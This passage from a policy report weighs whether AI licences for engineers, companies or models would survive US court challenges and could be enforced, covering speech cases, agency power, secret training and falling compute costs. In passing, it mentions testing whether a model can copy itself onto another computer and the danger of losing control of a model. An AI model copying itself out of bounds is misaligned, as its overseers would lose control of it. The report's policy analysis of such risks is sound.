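The ranking for newcomers has the most evidence, since economists have measured how licences restrict entry to many occupations, though not to AI engineering. The ranking for favouritism relies on a few American decisions in 2026 and on how many chances each design gives officials to play favourites. The best evidence on weak rules comes from the Gujarat experiment and the records of professional boards, neither of which involved AI.

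A company permit with a high trigger is therefore the design least likely to shut out small competitors. Its greatest weakness is that companies choose their own verifiers. This is also the easiest weakness to fix, because lawmakers could ban the practice without changing the rest of the design.

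## Could each kind of licence survive in court and be enforced?

An AI company that failed to get a licence would probably sue, and it could afford very good lawyers. It might argue that the law restricts free speech, that Congress never gave the agency this power, or that officials reached their decision unfairly. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines these arguments under American law and concludes that a carefully written licence for AI models could survive them. The paper covers licences for companies only briefly and licences for people not at all, and these raise some different problems.

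### When is computer code speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, and code sometimes counts as speech. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sent the State Department an encryption program called Snuffle and papers explaining it. Federal rules controlled encryption software like weapons, so he needed a licence to export it, which could include publishing it online. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against the government in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The court found that the licensing rules burdened scientific expression, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked procedural safeguards.

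Bernstein's victory has little force as a precedent because the court later withdrew the opinion (IT Law Wiki, *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*). The case also concerned source code, the version of a program that people write and read.

A newer case concerned a New Jersey law that made it a crime to send files for 3D-printing guns to anyone in the state who was not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment covers some code, but not purely functional code that nobody uses, or means to use, for expression. The company that published the files lost because it had not described them well enough for the court to tell whether the First Amendment covered them. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates needs any further sign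 of expressiveness to count as speech.

Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect the algorithms that developers use to train models, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They doubt courts would protect a model's weights, since nobody can read trillions of numbers as a message. If they are right, a government could restrict releasing a model more easily than publishing a training method. But a university that publishes weights for other researchers to study could argue that it is using them for expression, and the Third Circuit's test might favour it.

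### Asking permission to publish

A licensing requirement could be lawful even if releasing a model counts as speech. American judges are very suspicious of a "prior restraint", a rule that stops speech before it happens, but they accept some licensing schemes if the law sets clear standards, officials decide promptly, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal.

An AI regulator's duty to justify a refusal would make it hard to copy drug approval, which puts the burden of proof on the company. If a developer's tests were too weak to show whether its model was dangerous, the regulator might have to approve the model.

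The government may not need these safeguards if the rule is "content-neutral", meaning that it applies regardless of the message. A test of whether a model can copy itself onto another computer is probably content-neutral, because it concerns what the model does. The government would then have to show only that the rule substantially serves an important interest.

A test of whether a model explains how to make a biological weapon is closer to a rule about content. Courts would probably apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a rule that restricts little more speech than necessary, and few laws survive it. Mark and Scher are fairly optimistic about this one because of *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity from teaching terrorist groups, even about peaceful ways to settle disputes, without proof that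 either group was about to attack. Mark and Scher think judges would accept the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons more readily than the danger of losing control of a model, which could seem too speculative.

### Licences for people after *Chiles v. Salazar*

The most important recent case for licensing engineers is *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), which concerns a counsellor. Colorado banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, who treats clients only by talking to them, argued that the ban restricted her speech. On 31 March, the Supreme Court ruled in her favour by eight votes to one. It held that the ban, as applied to her, favoured one viewpoint, because she could support a client's gender transition but could not help a client who wanted to avoid one. It sent the case back because the lower courts had not examined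 the ban strictly enough.

The ruling built on *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the court refused to give professionals' speech less protection than other people's. The court allowed two exceptions. A state can require professionals to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts in commercial speech, and it can regulate their conduct even if this incidentally affects what they say.

An exam for AI engineers looks fairly safe, since the Supreme Court noted that licensing laws have traditionally tested qualifications. A rule against releasing a model without certain tests looks fairly safe too, because it concerns conduct. But a board that punished an engineer for telling clients that fears about AI are exaggerated would probably lose in court. A law that stopped unlicensed people from writing training algorithms would also be risky if courts treat those algorithms as speech. Legislators could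 reduce that risk by requiring a licence for an action instead, such as starting a large training run or approving a release.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson warned in her dissent that the decision threatens many licensing and malpractice rules, according to the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *The Counselor Will See You Now—And So Will the First Amendment*. Sharma's plan for AI engineers depends on both kinds of rules. The majority saw less danger to speech from malpractice suits, because the victim must prove that the professional's mistake caused an injury. A lawsuit over harmful advice under Sharma's plan might therefore survive where a licensing board's ban on the same advice would not.

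### Companies have a weaker speech claim

A company permit can largely avoid these problems. Rules about how a business guards its computers or vets its staff regulate conduct, and courts usually uphold economic rules that are rationally connected to a legitimate aim. Mark and Scher cite a ruling that let a federal agency require sellers of automated trading software to register.

A company permit is most open to legal challenge over what it makes the company publish. Under *NIFLA*, a government could probably make a developer disclose the date of a safety test. An estimate of the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe is harder to defend as a plain and uncontroversial fact, because experts disagree widely. A law would be safer if it required the company to publish its test results and let readers draw their own conclusions.

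### Who has the power to create a licence?

A federal licence for AI would almost certainly need an act of Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court stopped the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing power companies away from coal, because Congress had not clearly authorised such a large change. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of their own powers. Mark and Scher find no agency with clear authority over frontier models in general. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can write voluntary standards but cannot enforce them, and the Defense Production Act exists mainly to secure supplies for national defence.

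The export letter that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 shows that relying on an older law is legally uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal basis plausible. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that a user receives only an answer, not the weights or source code, so it is hard to argue that the company has exported the model.

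State legislatures can create licences on their own authority, as they already do for doctors and electricians. They could license AI engineers or companies without waiting for Congress, though a federal law could override the state licences.

A new federal agency would then need time to write its rules. The White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a draft, the public usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office can take another 90 days to review the final version. Those steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time officials spend drafting the rule and answering comments. The FRONTIER Act would allow only 180 days for its main rules. If the agency wants to send companies a standard questionnaire, a separate approval process can take more than 200 days.

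Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing from the budget office's review and from public comment. Officials could then update a test before it became obsolete, but they could also more easily adopt a bad test or one that favours a particular company. Congress could keep public comment for the main rules and waive it for technical updates. In either case, the agency would have to give reasons and evidence for its standards, because courts strike down rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious".

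### What can a rejected applicant demand?

A licence holder usually has stronger rights than an applicant. The Constitution requires fair procedure before the government takes away property, which can include a licence if the holder has a legitimate claim to keep it. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a teacher on a one-year contract had no right to a hearing when a state university did not renew the contract. But in *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia had to consider whether an uninsured driver might be at fault for a crash before suspending the driver's licence.

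A regulator that wanted to revoke an AI licence would normally have to notify the holder and hold a hearing before an impartial decision-maker. In an emergency, it could act before holding a hearing. In 1908, the Supreme Court let Chicago seize spoiled food without a prior hearing, and Mark and Scher expect judges to treat an imminently dangerous model the same way.

They also suggest that licences should expire, so that nobody can claim a right to keep one for ever. Expiry suits licences for models, which developers will probably replace soon anyway. A company that has spent billions of dollars on data centres would have much more to lose, and would probably fight a refusal to renew as hard as a revocation. The difficulty with licensing engineers is that thousands of them could each demand a hearing. A panel of AI engineers might also be biased if its members worked for the accused engineer's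 competitors.

A developer could also sue on the ground that officials had singled it out. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from one homeowner before connecting her to the water supply, but only 15 feet from others. The Supreme Court let her sue, although she belonged to no group that suffers discrimination. Such claims rarely succeed, because the government wins if it had any rational reason for the difference. A regulator can protect itself by applying the same written tests to every developer and recording the results.

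### Could a developer train in secret?

Some developers might ignore a licensing law. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (AI as Normal Technology, 2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments could not stop them. Governments could make data centres report their biggest users, but as training became cheaper, officials would have to watch more and more computers, in every country where someone might train a model.

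Narayanan and Kapoor gave the example of Falcon, then one of the most capable open-weight language models. Its developer had trained it on 384 chips for 60 days, which they estimated would cost less than $1 million at the lower rental prices. They thought licensing would gain a few years at most. They also feared it would leave thousands of apps dependent on the same few models, so that a single security flaw could expose them all.

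But the largest training runs are much harder to hide than Falcon was. The machine that Microsoft built for OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 25 times as many chips. A cluster of 100,000 chips that each need about a kilowatt, including cooling, draws about 100 megawatts, roughly as much as 80,000 American homes. Its owner has to arrange that supply with a power company and buy the chips from one of a few manufacturers. A regulator could require chip sellers and data centres to report large customers. It would have to combine their reports, because a developer could otherwise avoid notice by renting a smaller cluster from each of several providers.

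The Biden administration ordered a version of this in 2023. Smith described plans for cloud companies to check their customers' identities and for developers to report on their next models. President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

Licensing can be useful even if criminals ignore it. A careless company with offices, investors and millions of customers can't easily operate in secret, and a licence could make it more careful.

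### When a billion-dollar model costs $12 million

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gets stronger with time, because many others will later be able to afford a model that only a few companies can afford today. The table shows how the cost of matching a model that takes $1 billion to train would fall at three different rates.

| How fast costs fall | Now | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
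|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44-fold in seven years | $1 billion | $339 million | $115 million | $39 million |
| By half every eight months | $1 billion | $125 million | $16 million | $2 million |
| Threefold every year | $1 billion | $111 million | $12 million | $1.4 million |

The first rate is Narayanan and Kapoor's figure for image-recognition models between 2012 and 2019. The second is Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for language models, which includes only the gains from better training methods. Cheaper chips would make costs fall faster, so threefold a year is a reasonable assumption if progress has continued at that pace.

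If the threefold saving came entirely from better methods, a run that now needs 100,000 chips would need only about 1,200 after four years. Many universities and medium-sized companies could afford that many chips, and a regulator would have to watch far more buildings to find such a run.

A licence therefore can't permanently keep a particular ability out of the wrong hands. It can only delay the spread, and the value of the delay depends on how people use the time. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, four years may be enough for most companies to repair them. If it can help design a biological weapon, the world would need better vaccines and detection, which could take longer. A licence with a rising threshold would still cover the newest models, but older abilities would gradually become available in models that don't need a licence.

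### Downloads, foreign companies and engineers who leave

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them, so withdrawing the model's approval or revoking the company's permit would not help. The people who alter the copies may be anonymous volunteers who hold no licence. Model approval has the best chance of preventing the harm, but only if officials test the model before publication and consider how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

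The United States could do little to enforce a company permit or personal licence against a foreign developer with no staff or property in the country. Model approval would give the government more control, because it can forbid American businesses to buy or host an unapproved model. But this ban would not stop people from downloading a Chinese model's weights, or criminals abroad from using the model against Americans.

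The United States has more influence over foreign developers that depend on its technology. Rozenshtein notes that in January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. Such a law could cover a foreign company that rents chips in Texas, but not one that owns enough chips in its own country.

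The biggest problem for personal licences is that engineers can move abroad. An engineer who lost an American licence could do the same work in London or Abu Dhabi, unless other countries agreed to recognise the ban. A company could also move its researchers abroad, but it would find it harder to give up American customers and data centres, so the threat of losing a company permit would still have some effect.

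Stricter controls could encourage people to leave. Rozenshtein warns that export controls on model weights could shut out foreign researchers at American companies, including some needed to fix the models' flaws.

A government could try to make important training methods secret, so that engineers could not legally publish or share them. Mark and Scher think courts would allow this only if publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. The closest precedent is from 1979, when a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

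### What the regulator must see, and who would look

Each design requires different information, and some of it is much easier for a company to hide.

| | Licence for people | Company permit | Model approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the regulator see? | Who did or approved each piece of work | Spending, security and use of models inside the company | Training runs, finished models and later changes |
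| Where can it get the evidence? | Signed records, complaints from colleagues | Accounts, inspections, whistleblowers | Data-centre reports, its own tests |
| What could it easily miss? | Work that unlicensed staff or AI did | A secret project in a subsidiary or abroad | A small training run, or a change after approval |
| Which staff does it need most? | Examiners and investigators | Accountants and security specialists | AI researchers and weapons experts |

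The number of staff the regulator needs would depend heavily on what it licenses and what counts as a new model. If there were ten frontier companies and the regulator put 12 inspectors in each, it would need 120 inspectors. Suppose instead that it approves models, each company releases four important ones a year, and each review takes 15 experts two months. The 40 reviews would keep 100 experts busy all year. But if weekly updates counted as new models, there would be about 500 reviews a year, and the regulator would need 1,250 experts.

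A licensing board for engineers might be cheaper. If it licensed 20,000 people, received complaints about 1 percent of them each year and gave each investigator ten cases, it would need only 20 investigators, plus staff to run the exam. But it would learn about bad work only when somebody reported it, and colleagues may keep quiet because they hold shares in the company.

Hiring these experts would be difficult. Smith pointed out in 2024 that most people who understood machine learning worked in companies and universities, and that the federal government had too few of them. Contractors could help at first, but he thought the regulator would eventually need its own specialists and enough computing power to run experiments.

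Smith suggested that the regulator could be part of the Commerce Department or the Energy Department, or a new agency. Commerce has experience with export controls on chips. Energy has national laboratories with supercomputers and scientists who already handle nuclear secrets, which would help it test models for knowledge of weapons. Neither department supervises whole companies the way bank regulators do, so issuing company permits would be largely new work for either one.
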